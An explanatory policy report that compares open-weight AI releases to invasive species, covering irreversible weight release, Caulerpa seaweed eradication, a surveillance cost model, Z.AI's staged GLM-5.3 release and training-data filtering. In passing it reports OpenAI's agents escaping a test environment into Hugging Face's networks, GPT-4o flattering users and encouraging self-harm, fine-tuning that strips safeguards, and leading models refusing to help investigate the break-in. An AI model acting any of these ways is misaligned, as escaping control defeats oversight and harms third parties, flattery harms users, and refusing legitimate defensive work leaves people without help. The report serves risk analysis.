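# Governing AI hazards that cannot be eliminated once released

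## What cannot be undone when an AI model is released

Some AI hazards will persist even after people decide to get rid of them. If a developer releases a model that anyone can download, then deletes the original and stops distributing it, the copies on other people's computers will still work. Conservation agencies have faced similar problems for more than a century with invasive species, which are plants or animals that people have carried to a new place, where they establish themselves, spread and do harm. Agencies sometimes manage to remove an invasive species completely. More often they try to keep it out of places it has not yet reached, or keep its numbers down, for as long as it is there.

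### Weights and who holds them

An AI model like those behind today's chatbots consists mostly of numbers called weights. Training adjusts billions of weights until the model does its tasks well, and the finished weights contain what it has learned. They are stored as a file. Training a leading model is very expensive, but copying the file costs almost nothing, and anyone with the file and enough computing power can run and alter the model.

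Developers offer models to the public in two main ways. A hosted model stays on servers that its developer or another company controls. Users send it requests over the internet but never hold the weights, and the host can switch the model off. An open-weight model has weights that anyone may download, often from Hugging Face, the main public repository for such files. People commonly call these models "open source". Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) object in *Beyond the Binary* that the term traditionally implies publishing the code and data as well, which many AI developers keep to themselves. The weights are the part that matters for control because they are enough to run and change the model.

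Developers chose to release most of the model weights that are now public, but an insider can also leak weights and an intruder can steal them. In principle, an AI agent, a model that operates software on its own, could also copy its own weights to an outside computer. In the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident of 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped an internal test environment and got into Hugging Face's networks, but they did not copy their weights out. The weights kept running on OpenAI's own computers throughout, according to *On the Loose* (2026), a commentary from the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank. OpenAI could therefore still shut the agents down. A developer whose weights have leaked cannot shut down the outside copies, which leaves it in much the same position as one that published its weights on purpose.

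### What the developer loses

A company that hosts a model can monitor how people use it, limit how much they use it, ban users, investigate abuse, improve the safeguards and withdraw the model. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists these powers and points out that the company loses all of them over any copy that is downloaded.

The host of an AI model can roll out a fix to everyone at once, while the developer of an open-weight model depends on users to adopt it (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) recounts how OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, in April 2025, then went back to the previous version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. Later that year OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b with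 open weights, and people were soon downloading it from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month. If evaluators had found the same fault in that model, OpenAI could have published a corrected version and asked people to switch, but it could not have made them. Taking the file down from a repository makes it harder to find, but anyone who kept a copy can post it again.

Safeguards are also hard to preserve after release. Hosts usually run filters alongside a model to block dangerous requests and answers, but a person running the weights at home can leave the filters out. Developers also train models to refuse harmful requests, and the effects of that training are part of the released file. They rarely withstand a determined user, who can fine-tune the model, which means training it further, usually on a much smaller set of examples. Fine-tuning can teach a model a new language or a medical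 specialty, but it can also remove refusals or add harmful abilities. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any model's safeguards, and that developers can at most make the work burdensome. They count thousands of open-weight text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. Only one person needs the skill to do this, since everyone else can download the altered copy, or derivative. Fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken safeguards by accident, and Özcan and colleagues warn that standard tests often miss the change.

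Legal terms still apply after a model is downloaded, but users can ignore them. Meta's licence for its open-weight models prohibited military use, yet Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Chinese military users used the models anyway.

The largest open-weight models need a great deal of computing power and some expertise to run and fine-tune. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, therefore expect misuse of the most capable ones to be concentrated among well-resourced groups. The framework is a joint document of Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organization, and Z.AI, a Chinese company that releases open-weight models. It also describes the benefits of openness at length. Outside researchers can inspect the model, hospitals and firms can run it without sending data to anyone, and speakers of languages that large companies neglect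 can adapt it. Some benefits come directly from the developer's loss of control. For example, a business that builds on downloaded weights knows that no provider can change the model or take it away.

The decision to open a model is unusual because, as Tse and colleagues note, it can never be reversed, whereas a developer can always open a closed model later. Holding back for a few months keeps both choices available but withholds the benefits in the meantime.

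### A file and a capability

The hazard discussed so far is a particular set of weights, copies of which are in unknown hands. Debates about AI release often confuse this with a second hazard, the capability itself. Once a developer has shown that a model can, for example, find and exploit software flaws by itself, others know that it can be done and can train their own models to do it without the original weights.

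Before releasing gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI ran biology tests covering the kind of practical laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting that could help someone make a biological weapon. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that the model came within 1.2 percentage points of OpenAI's best closed model. Two open-weight models from Chinese companies, DeepSeek R1-0528 and Kimi K2, did about as well. Even if OpenAI had then been able to delete every copy of gpt-oss-120b, anyone who wanted that level of help could have downloaded one of the Chinese models.

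A capability can also spread when a developer never releases the model's weights. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models for the government, estimates in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that leading open-weight models are four to seven months behind comparable closed ones at hacking. Keeping weights secure is still worthwhile because it stops outsiders from using that model without its safeguards and gives defenders some months to prepare, but it does not keep the capability scarce for good.

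A measure can work well against one of these hazards and do nothing about the other. If every large website agreed to remove a dangerous model, fewer people would come across the file, but a rival company could publish an equivalent the next week. Fixing the software flaws that AI systems are good at finding protects people from every model with that skill, including future models, but it doesn't stop the file from circulating.

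### The invasion curve

Ecologists commonly plot a biological invasion as the area a species occupies over time. The curve stays near zero while the species is absent or confined to a few spots, climbs steeply as populations multiply, and levels off once the species has filled the places where it can live. Different stages call for different responses. The *Invasive Plants and Animals Policy Framework* (2010), from the Australian state of Victoria, includes a version of this curve with rough economic returns for each response. A dollar spent on prevention returns about 100 dollars, compared with 25 for eradication, 5 to 10 for containment, and 1 to 5 for protecting valued places from a species that is already everywhere.

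There are four responses to an invader that has got past prevention. *Prepare, Respond, and Recover* (Hester and Bland, 2024), a textbook chapter on biosecurity, describes all four, though it uses different names for some of them.

Eradication means removing every individual of a species, including seeds, from a defined area where new arrivals are unlikely. It works best on islands, where 85% of about 1,200 attempts to eradicate mammals succeeded.

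Containment means keeping an invasive species inside a boundary, or slowing its movement across one. Australians built many thousands of kilometres of fences against rabbits. Hester and Bland write that most containment programmes relying on physical barriers have failed.

With suppression, managers accept that the species will stay, and they try to hold it at a level people can tolerate. In Australia, the caterpillars of an Argentine moth, *Cactoblastis*, have suppressed the prickly pear, an introduced cactus. Using one species to suppress another is called biological control.

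Adaptation leaves an invasive species in place and makes what it harms less vulnerable. In the Seychelles, rats threatened a rare black parrot, and extensive rat control did not reduce the threat. Conservationists then put up nest boxes that rats could not get into, and the parrots bred more successfully.

These responses can overlap, and managers often clear small outlying populations while they contain the main one.

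### Why the options narrow

Eradicating an invasive species gets harder as it spreads, because people have to search the whole area, treat what they find, and return to check. Hester and Bland summarize a review of 136 eradication programmes that examined how quickly the authorities had reacted, how well prepared they were, whether the site was an island, and how large an area the invader had covered. Only the size of the area had a statistically significant relationship with success. For weeds, the Victorian Government cites an analysis in which eradication almost never worked beyond 1,000 hectares, or ten square kilometres. Eradication can also take decades. Seeds of Scotch broom, an invasive shrub, can lie in the soil for 20 to 25 years, so new plants can appear long after every visible one has been killed.

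Containment stays affordable for longer, partly because an infestation's edge grows more slowly than its area. If a circular infestation doubles its radius, managers have four times the area to search but only twice the edge to guard. The advantage disappears when the species can travel long distances, since a seed or insect that lands far beyond the barrier starts a new infestation with its own edge.

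North American authorities went through most of the sequence with the emerald ash borer, a beetle that attacks ash trees. They tried to eradicate it, but it had spread too far. They switched to containment, then to controlling outlying populations after it appeared beyond the containment zone, and finally to biological control. The beetle still costs cities, property owners and the timber trade hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

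Late responses are also expensive because the work never ends. According to the Pacific Invasives Initiative's *Invasive Species Management Options*, eradication costs a lot at the start and relatively little afterwards, while continuing control costs less at first but has to be paid for indefinitely. If the work stops, the invader recovers. Long campaigns also give the target time to adapt to the poison or trap.

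The curve is a generalization and does not fit every species. Fleming, Ballard and colleagues (2017), in *Invasive species and their impacts on agri-ecosystems*, consider it reasonable for pests that advance slowly along a clear front. They think it may mislead for wild dogs, which roam widely, or for plants with wind-blown seeds, because protecting one valued site achieves little when the invader ranges over a much larger area. They also doubt that movement along the curve has to be one-way, since reducing an established population to low numbers might make containment possible again, though they say this idea needs more research. Biological control is another exception. It comes late in an invasion, yet Australia's efforts against weeds since 1903 have returned about 23 dollars for each dollar spent.

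### Choosing when nothing ends the problem

Under the ecologists' definition, eradication requires removing every individual and making new arrivals unlikely. Both conditions are hard to meet for AI, because nobody has a list of the copies of a released model, and any company able to train a similar model could reproduce a capability that another has demonstrated. The remaining options are containment, suppression and adaptation, along with whatever a developer or government can do before release. All of them cost money or forgo benefits, and none fully eliminates the hazard. How should a government or company choose between them, and how would it know when to switch?

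Some writers explicitly compare AI to invasive species. After the attack on Hugging Face, Perrigo (2026) used the comparison in a TIME magazine article, *How Rogue AI Could Act Like an Invasive Species*, to explain what an AI escape might involve. The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels have warned about AI systems that could reproduce and evolve. They expect any imperfect control on such systems to favour the ones that evade it, much as pesticides favour resistant pests, according to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*. *The Ecology of AI Risk* (Geist, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) derives three indicators of AI risk from mathematical models of populations and ecosystems. Perrigo and the evolutionary researchers are concerned with AI that spreads by its own actions, whereas released weights,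 for now, spread because people copy them.

Much of AI policy arrives at similar choices without drawing on ecology. Özcan and colleagues want developers to open advanced models in tiers as evidence of safety accumulates, which is a form of prevention. Tse and colleagues recommend more cautious thresholds for open-weight models than for hosted ones because so few controls remain after release. They also count a society's resilience among the factors that determine how dangerous a release would be. AISI wants organizations to strengthen their defences against hacking before today's most advanced capabilities become available without safeguards, which an ecologist would call adaptation.

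## Caulerpa seaweed in California and the Mediterranean: what early detection is worth

Prevention sometimes fails, and a new invader can grow for years before anyone notices. *Caulerpa taxifolia*, a bright green tropical seaweed popular with aquarium owners, got into the Mediterranean in 1984 and had probably reached a Californian lagoon by 1996. The aquarium strain smothers rock, sand and seagrass, and boat anchors carry torn fragments that take hold elsewhere. The seaweed spread to seven Mediterranean countries, but California eradicated it in six years for $7–8 million.

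### Monaco, 1984

In 1984, an employee of Monaco's Oceanographic Museum, which kept the seaweed in its tanks, noticed it growing in the sea below the building. Columbia University's *Introduced Species Summary Project* puts the first patch at about one square metre. Meinesz and Hesse, in *Introduction et invasion de l'algue tropicale Caulerpa taxifolia en Méditerranée nord-occidentale*, write that museum divers told them about it only in 1989. When the two biologists dived there that August, they found unbroken cover between 5 and 35 metres down. They asked diving clubs to look out for it, and in the summer of 1990 reports came in from 3 kilometres east of Monaco and from near Toulon, 150 kilometres west. At the eastern site, patches no more than a metre across in July measured two to three metres by November, so their area had at least quadrupled.

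The seaweed covered about a hectare within five years of its escape. While it was still that small, the French and Monégasque authorities each denied that it was in their jurisdiction, according to Times Higher Education's *Green menance in a sea of red tape*. By 1997 it covered about 4,500 hectares. *Définition d'une politique et d'une stratégie globale de gestion concertées du chlorobionte* (Barcelo, Cottalorda and colleagues, 2016) puts the area eventually affected at 16,000 hectares or more, over half of it off France.

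### California, 2000

On 12 June 2000, divers were surveying eelgrass for a power plant in Agua Hedionda Lagoon, north of San Diego, when their leader spotted a plant that did not belong there. Specialists identified it within days, state and federal agencies agreed to eradicate it, and treatment began 17 days after the discovery. Anderson describes in *California’s reaction to Caulerpa taxifolia* how the agencies chose a method. They tested several aquatic herbicides and household bleach on samples in small containers, and only the bleach did obvious damage within hours. A trial of dredging stirred up so much mud that the divers could not see. The agencies chose to cover each colony with black plastic sheeting, seal the edges with bags of gravel, and pump liquid chlorine underneath. Chlorine tablets were easier to handle for small colonies. Researchers later took sediment from under the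 sheets and kept it in conditions suited to the seaweed's regrowth. No seaweed grew back, though native eelgrass sprouted from several samples.

The lagoon held an estimated 1,047 square metres of the seaweed at the start and 0.4 square metres two years later, according to the eradication contractor's report, *Eradication and Surveillance of Caulerpa taxifolia within Agua Hedionda Lagoon, Carlsbad, California* (Woodfield and Merkel, 2006). Divers found the last plant in September 2002. They searched for three more years, swimming a metre apart along lines laid across the whole lagoon, because showing that a species is gone takes far longer than killing the last plants anyone can find. The agencies announced success at the lagoon and at a second site, Huntington Harbour, in a July 2006 news release, *Caulerpa Taxifolia Eradication* (2006).

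Searching accounted for much of the expense. In 2005 the lagoon programme spent about $524,000, mostly on surveys that found nothing, bringing its total since 2000 to $3.34 million. California Water Boards (2021) put the cost for both sites at more than $7 million, and Los Angeles Times' *Invasive algae species in Newport Harbor is not 100% gone* (2022) puts it at $7.7 million, excluding staff time. The lagoon programme cost about $3,200 per square metre of seaweed. At that rate, clearing 16,000 hectares would cost around $500 billion. A bigger job would surely be cheaper per square metre, but no plausible saving would have made the Californian method affordable across the Mediterranean.

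### What differed besides speed

California succeeded even though it took longer than Monaco to detect the seaweed. The museum employee in Monaco saw a patch of about a square metre in the year it appeared, whereas Woodfield and Merkel think the seaweed had been in Agua Hedionda for at least four years before the divers came across it. But California acted much faster once the seaweed had been sighted.

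One reason is that Californian officials recognized the seaweed. The United States had put the species on its federal list of noxious weeds in 1999 because of what had happened in the Mediterranean, and Anderson thinks this saved weeks or months. Money also came quickly. A regional water board official treated the invasion like an oil spill, which released $100,000 in emergency funds almost at once and sped up the permits. The owner of the power plant also contributed, and already had divers in the water. The agencies and local groups formed the Southern California Caulerpa Action Team, which had no legal powers of its own but gave them a single plan. The city of Carlsbad then restricted boating, fishing and anchoring in the lagoon, and in 2001 the state banned the sale and possession of nine *Caulerpa* species.

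The California sites were also easier to treat than Monaco. Agua Hedionda covers about 150 hectares and the infested basins at Huntington Harbour about 4, and both are sheltered. The museum at Monaco stands on an exposed coast, where the seaweed was soon growing at a depth of 35 metres. Even so, of the 11 experts who reviewed the California programme, 6 put its chances of success below 50% and the other 5 put them at around 80%.

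Two neighbouring French islands offer a closer comparison, since they share a sea, a climate and a national park authority. At Port-Cros, the park began yearly searches as soon as the seaweed appeared in 1994. The main anchorage still had up to a hundred colonies scattered over a hectare in the early 2000s, and divers did not bring them under control until 2007. Barcelo and colleagues report no sightings from late 2012 through 2015. At Porquerolles, people noticed the first colonies in 1995, but the park did not start work there until 2004, when the seaweed had already spread too far to eradicate. The park tried to keep three valuable sites clear, then only one as the seaweed advanced and state funding fell.

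Delay seems to have mattered a great deal at the islands, even on an open coast, although the park also had stronger legal responsibility for Port-Cros. Early action at Port-Cros did not end the work, because any of the several hundred boats that anchor there each year may bring fragments from elsewhere. In autumn 2015 about 20 divers spent 97 hours underwater searching 20 hectares and found no seaweed.

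How much damage California avoided is less certain than the celebrations implied. The 2006 news release stated that the seaweed had permanently displaced native life in the Mediterranean, but by then it was already retreating there. Barcelo and colleagues date the start of the decline to 2003–2005, after which growth slowed, colonies thinned and some vanished. NEMESIS's *Species Regional Summary*, an entry in a database of marine invaders, puts the French peak later, in 2007. Nobody has established why the seaweed declined, and it has recovered at some sites since 2011. The Californian programme may still have been a bargain, but its value depends on what the seaweed would have done over several decades, which no one could have known in 2000.

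### A second species arrives

Eradication in 2006 did not prevent another introduction. In early 2021, divers from a local environmental group found a related species, *Caulerpa prolifera*, in Newport Bay, south of Los Angeles. It was the first record of the species in Californian waters, and Orange County Coastkeeper's *Caulerpa Prolifera Invasion* suggests that someone had dumped aquarium water. Removal began in July, about four months after the discovery. Parts of the patch had broken up and become buried in sand, which made them hard to remove. By March 2022 officials had spent about $640,000 and expected to need $285,000 more for the first phase, to be followed by two or three years of surveys. The California Department of Fish and Wildlife's *Report Sightings of Caulerpa* reports that recent surveys found no new growth, but it does not declare the species eradicated.

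The same species was found in San Diego Bay, at the Coronado Cays, in 2023 and has since spread within the bay, according to the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Eradication of the Founding Population and Delineation of Caulerpa prolifera*. The Coronado Times' *More Caulerpa Patches Discovered* reported that just over $900,000 had been committed to the response, with another $2.2 million pending. The Port of San Diego declared a local emergency in November 2023. It announced that it had renewed the declaration 18 times by January 2026, most recently until 15 March 2026, and that there was a new $200,000 grant for surveys and removal.

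California had an experienced team and agreed standards for surveys and removal when these two outbreaks began, but it still depends on people seeing the plant. Biologists can detect many aquatic species from traces of DNA in the water, but this does not currently work for *C. prolifera* (Dawson 2024). Searches still rely mainly on divers, who are expensive.

### How much to spend on looking

A simple model helps show how much searching is worth paying for. Suppose harmful invasions arrive at an average rate of *b* a year. Each one grows exponentially at rate *g*, and the cost of removing it grows in proportion to its size, so if immediate removal costs *K*, removal after *t* years costs *K*e^(*gt*). Searchers find each invasion at rate *λ*, so it stays hidden for 1/*λ* years on average.

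Averaging this cost over all the possible waiting times multiplies *K* by *λ*/(*λ* − *g*). The expected cost of removal is therefore

*bKλ*/(*λ* − *g*) a year, provided that *λ* is greater than *g*.

If *λ* is less than or equal to *g*, the average cost has no upper limit. Managers still find many invasions early, but the few that stay hidden grow so large that they dominate the average. A real invader eventually runs out of habitat, and managers would give up on removing it well before then, so in practice they face the cost of living with it permanently.

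Searching also costs money. If each dollar a year buys *a* units of detection rate, surveillance costs *λ*/*a* a year. Adding the two costs and minimizing the total gives the best detection rate:

*λ* = *g* + √(*abKg*).

The table below uses invented numbers for illustration. One invasion arrives every five years (*b* = 0.2), each grows about 65% a year (*g* = 0.5), and immediate removal costs $1 million. Each unit of detection rate costs $1 million a year.

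| Detection rate *λ* | Average time hidden | Surveillance per year | Removal per year | Total per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or less | 2 years or more | $0.5m or less | no upper limit | no upper limit |
| 0.6 | 20 months | $0.6m | $1.2m | $1.8m |
| 0.82 (best) | 15 months | $0.82m | $0.52m | $1.33m |
| 1.5 | 8 months | $1.5m | $0.3m | $1.8m |

Spending too little on surveillance is riskier than spending too much. An agency that spends $0.22 million a year less than the best amount has the same total cost as one that spends $0.68 million more. An agency unsure how fast a species grows should therefore lean towards searching more. *Caulerpa* grows much faster than the invader in the table. Even if it only quadrupled in a year, searchers would have to find it within about nine months on average to keep the expected cost finite.

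The model can also represent a delay between finding an invader and treating it. At the same growth rate, California's 17-day delay would add about 2% to the cost of removal, while a five-year delay like Monaco's would multiply it by 12. An agency that already responds within weeks would get most of any further savings from finding invaders sooner.

Two of the model's simplifications bias it in opposite directions. It treats a large invasion as no easier to find than a small one, but in trials at Agua Hedionda, divers found 89 of 90 plastic plants a metre wide and only about half to two-thirds of the smaller ones in 2005. Very large invasions should therefore stay hidden less often than the model implies. The model also assumes that removal always works if someone pays for it, and the experience at Porquerolles casts doubt on that.

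### The price of doing nothing

The model compares ways of finding and removing an invader, but an agency also has to know what would happen if it did neither. *The cost of doing nothing about a sleeper weed* (Bourdôt, Buddenhagen and Chu, 2023) estimates this for Chilean needle grass in New Zealand. A sleeper weed is one that has established itself but not yet spread far. This grass occupies about 3,100 hectares of sheep and beef pasture and could spread to almost 4 million. Its sharp seeds burrow into animals' wool, skin and flesh and can blind them. Farmers therefore have to keep livestock off infested fields for three months each summer, which the paper assumes costs them 25% of their earnings.

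The researchers simulated 200 years of unchecked spread and added up the lost earnings as a present value, which gives less weight to losses further in the future. Discounting at 3% a year, they put the loss at NZ$192 million if the grass takes 201 years to fill 90% of its potential range, and NZ$1.16 billion if it takes 100. Preventing all further spread would justify spending up to NZ$5.3 million a year in the slower case and NZ$34 million in the faster one. These limits assume that the work would succeed, and the researchers did not estimate what it would cost.

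The discount rate matters as much as the biology. At 8%, the loss in the slower case falls from NZ$192 million to under NZ$10 million, and the justified spending falls from NZ$5.3 million a year to NZ$340,000. A loss of $1 million a century from now is worth about $52,000 today at 3%, but only about $450 at 8%. Anyone who applies a high rate to a slow-spreading species will therefore nearly always conclude that action can be delayed.

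The result also depends on who is paying. In the slower case, each of the three regions that already have the grass stands to lose between NZ$17 million and NZ$23 million, far less than the country as a whole. A regional council that counts only the losses to its own farms will spend too little, because much of the benefit of stopping the grass goes to places the grass has not reached.

A slow invader does leave more time to act. Bourdôt and colleagues point out that eradication or containment may remain realistic for many years after it establishes, whereas people rarely detect fast spreaders soon enough. The study compares preventing further spread with never acting, so it does not estimate what a delay of, say, five years would cost New Zealand.

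### When early detection is not worth buying

In the illustration, an agency has to spend $0.5 million a year on surveillance before it gets any control over its expected costs, however rarely invaders arrive. With one invasion every five years, the best programme costs $1.33 million a year, or about $6.7 million per invasion. The agency should start only if an invasion left alone would do at least that much harm. With one invasion every fifty years, the threshold rises to $36 million. This comparison makes surveillance look better than it is, because it assumes that nobody would find the invader without a paid programme. In Agua Hedionda, divers hired for other work found the seaweed.

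False alarms add to the cost of early detection. The brown treesnake wiped out most native forest birds on Guam, an island in the western Pacific, and a US-led team responds to reports of it on snake-free islands. *Inferring the absence of an incipient population during a rapid response* (Yackel Adams, Lardner and colleagues, 2018) counts more than 23 deployments since 2002, none of which confirmed a new population. After a trap caught one young snake on the island of Rota in 2014, searchers covered 639 kilometres of survey lines at night. Given the researchers' plausible estimate of how visible the snakes are, the search had a 99% chance of finding at least one if there was one snake for every four hectares, but only a 17% chance if there was one per square kilometre. The deployments may still be worthwhile because a repeat of what happened on Guam would be so damaging, but for a less destructive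 species the same record would be a good reason to stop.

Some arrivals need no response. *Caulerpa taxifolia* also escaped from an aquarium in Japan, where the winter cold killed it. If an agency had covered that patch with plastic, it would have recorded a success even though the seaweed would have died anyway. In the model, *b* should therefore count only the invasions that would do serious harm, but nobody can be sure which those are when they are discovered. Checking a species' record elsewhere takes little effort and helps, as it did in California.

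Detection is also of little use to people who cannot act on it. Surveys on the French mainland near Port-Cros had found several hectares of seaweed spreading through a busy anchorage, but in 2015 there were no staff even to search that stretch of coast. Testing AI models before release has the same limitation, because a worrying result only helps if the developer is still able and willing to change its plans. Anderson compared most American plans for responding to aquatic invaders to a design for a fire department with no station, firefighters or equipment. He proposed giving several state and federal agencies at least $500,000 each for emergencies. He also suggested rehearsing the response to each likely invader, at an estimated cost of $5,000 per species, to find out who would make the calls, who owned the site and who had authority to act.

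## GLM-5.3 and filtered training data: decisions taken before release

Before publishing a model's weights, a developer can respond to a worrying test result by delaying the release, limiting who gets access or cancelling the release. Once the weights are public, the developer can't withdraw them from circulation. In California, by contrast, divers found the invasive alga *Caulerpa taxifolia* several years late and could still kill it.

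Developers have used the time before release in two main ways. They can hold the weights back while testers study the model, as the Chinese company Z.AI did with GLM-5.3 in August 2026. They can also start much earlier by leaving dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it.

### GLM-5.3

Z.AI announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. It made the model by further training GLM-5.2, whose weights it had published in June. According to Z.AI's documentation page, *GLM-5.3*, this training included exercises in finding software flaws. Z.AI expected the model to get better at that, but did not expect it to learn so quickly to plan complete attacks in several stages. GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, which tests how well a model can exploit real flaws, up from 24.4% for GLM-5.2.

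Z.AI said it would withhold the weights for two weeks of testing and strengthening, and would give selected security partners access in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that a Concordia AI researcher told Reuters he knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese lab had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds.

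A later framework from Concordia AI and Z.AI presents the release as a model of good practice. According to Tse and colleagues, vetted security partners evaluated GLM-5.3 first, wider hosted access followed, and Z.AI published the weights only once the safety evaluations were complete.

The order is less clear in Z.AI's own documentation, which offers GLM-5.3 to every subscriber to the company's coding service and mentions no earlier stage for partners only, although several Chinese security teams had been working with Z.AI's models since GLM-5.2. ChinaTechNews' *Z.ai Unveils GLM-5.3, a Revolutionary Open-Source Language Model* (2026) reports that subscribers already had access by 15 August. Partners and paying customers seem to have used the model during the same two weeks but with different functions available, since eWeek reports that Z.AI reserved sensitive exploit functions for the partners.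 The framework's only source for the order is a statement Z.AI posted on 14 August, which could describe a plan but could not show that the evaluation was complete.

The weights appeared on Hugging Face on 28 August according to Cornelißen's *GLM-5.3* (2026), or on 25 August according to noze's *GLM-5.3*. The licence allows anyone to run, fine-tune and sell services based on the model. It requires a security review only from organizations with annual revenue above $10 billion that want to offer the model to outside customers (IT之家, *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御*, 2026), so a criminal group would not need one.

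*GLM-5.3*, the model card that accompanies Z.AI's weights, gives the model's hacking scores but no findings from the two weeks of evaluation. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the testers found anything, or what Z.AI would have done if they had. By 6 September the card showed about 410,000 downloads in the past month and 37 compressed versions that others had made for smaller machines. Even so, Cornelißen puts the minimum hardware requirement at 217 gigabytes, which rules out ordinary laptops.

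Z.AI had still done more than it did for GLM-5.2. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government testing body, finished assessing GLM-5.2 on 8 July, 22 days after Z.AI released the weights. CAISI (2026) found that the model's safeguards allowed it to help develop software exploits, but the finding came too late to affect the release.

### Four dimensions and three zones

Tse and colleagues ask developers to consider four dimensions before a release.

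The deployment environment is the setting in which people will use the model and the controls that apply there. A host can keep this environment fairly uniform, but people who download the weights may run them in a hospital, in a bank or at home.

The threat source is whoever or whatever could cause harm. The framework distinguishes ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams, and groups with resources comparable to the model developer's, all of whom gain access at once when the weights are released openly.

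Enabling capability is what the model could contribute to harm without its safeguards. The developer of an open-weight model should estimate the most capability a well-resourced group could get from it by fine-tuning, instead of testing only the version it plans to publish.

Societal resilience is how well a society can withstand and recover from the harm. It depends on things like network security and whether companies that make DNA to order check what their customers are buying.

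A release crosses the threshold when the first three dimensions together exceed what the fourth can absorb. A model that is too dangerous to release this year could therefore be acceptable in two years, once defences have improved. The framework gives no formula for combining the dimensions, so two developers could draw different conclusions from the same evidence. It also refers to the resilience of "the receiving society", but a file on a public website is available to every society at once, including the least prepared.

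The assessment puts a model in one of three zones. A green model can be released with open weights because the remaining risk is broadly acceptable, even for maliciously fine-tuned copies. A yellow model has risks that are tolerable only with extra measures, such as staged release, access for approved researchers, or hosting while the developer decides whether to release the weights. A developer should suspend or postpone the release of a red model.

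Under the framework, if a developer concludes after release that a model belongs in the red zone, responses must move to the "ecosystem level" because nobody can reverse the release. For example, repositories can restrict downloads, and developers can share warnings and try to trace derivatives through identifying marks hidden in the weights. Tse and colleagues acknowledge that people can remove these marks with some effort.

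The yellow zone is the hardest to apply. If a model's risks are tolerable only because access is limited, they stop being tolerable when the limits end. Staging a release helps if the developer uses the time to find out whether the model is green, or to give defences time to improve. If the developer will publish the model whatever the testers find, staging only postpones the risk. The framework does not assign GLM-5.3 to a zone, but under it, publishing the weights made sense only if Z.AI judged that the risks from even a maliciously altered copy would be acceptable.

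### What openness adds, for good and ill

Supporters of open weights argue that a risk assessment should start from what the public would lose without them, and that leaving powerful AI to a few companies is itself a risk. Tse and colleagues group the benefits under transparency, research, adoption and the diffusion of power. Some research on how models work internally requires the weights. Smaller firms can build on a leading model without paying to train one, which increases competition. Countries with no leading AI company also gain a say in how the technology develops.

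Open weights can help defenders too. Axios reports that when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, leading American models refused to help investigate, so Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 instead. Z.AI points to 2,436 vulnerabilities that its models found in 269 software projects, one of them about 40 years old. That work shows the value of the models more than that of open weights, because Z.AI and its partners did it before GLM-5.3's weights were public.

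The economic benefits are harder to measure. Özcan and colleagues cite an estimate that open-source software will add about 2.2% to national incomes in the long run, but they found few studies of open-weight AI itself.

Supporters also argue that critics compare a release with the wrong alternative. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues proposed in their 2024 paper *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that assessments focus on marginal risk, meaning the risk a model adds beyond what people could already do with closed models or existing tools such as web search. If a model gives a criminal no more help than a search engine does, withholding it loses the model's benefits without preventing the crime.

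GLM-5.3's marginal risk, meaning the risk it added beyond models anyone could already download, was small for finding software flaws but considerable for exploiting them. Z.AI's model card compares it with Kimi K3, another leading open-weight model. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find flaws in software, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% and Kimi K3 scored 80.0%. On ExploitBench, the scores were 54.4% and 32.2%, and in a six-hour test of building attacks, GLM-5.3 completed 130 tasks and Kimi K3 completed 70.

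People disagree about how much this matters. Three days after the announcement, Greg Brockman, president of Z.AI's competitor OpenAI, warned that open-weight models with hacking skills near the state of the art would probably accelerate threats significantly. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this warning with US and British government tests of Kimi K3 in July. Kimi K3 did not manage to run code of its choice on the target, the most severe outcome, in any of ExploitBench's 41 tasks. The most capable closed models, with their safeguards off, did so in 20 tasks on average. The result is reassuring about Kimi K3, but GLM-5.3 scored much higher on the same benchmark a month later.

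### Leaving knowledge out

Further training can undo safeguards that developers add to a finished model, so some researchers have tried to keep models from learning dangerous material in the first place.

Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance*, published in August 2025. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights. They trained some on ordinary text and others on text from which they had removed documents containing knowledge relevant to biological weapons. To find these documents, they searched automatically for suspicious terms, and in some versions they then used a small AI classifier to select which of the flagged documents to remove. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

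The researchers then attacked their own models by fine-tuning them on biothreat-related text for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words). The filtered models were substantially resistant, outperforming existing safeguards added after training by more than a factor of ten. The researchers saw no loss of ability on unrelated subjects.

These experiments measured what the models knew, mostly through test questions about relevant biology, not whether the models could help someone make a weapon. The filtered models could still use dangerous information when it was in the prompt or a search tool found it. Filtering therefore offers less protection if the material is easy to find elsewhere and the model is good at using documents. GLM-5.3 is also much larger than the models tested, with 753 billion weights, over a hundred times as many.

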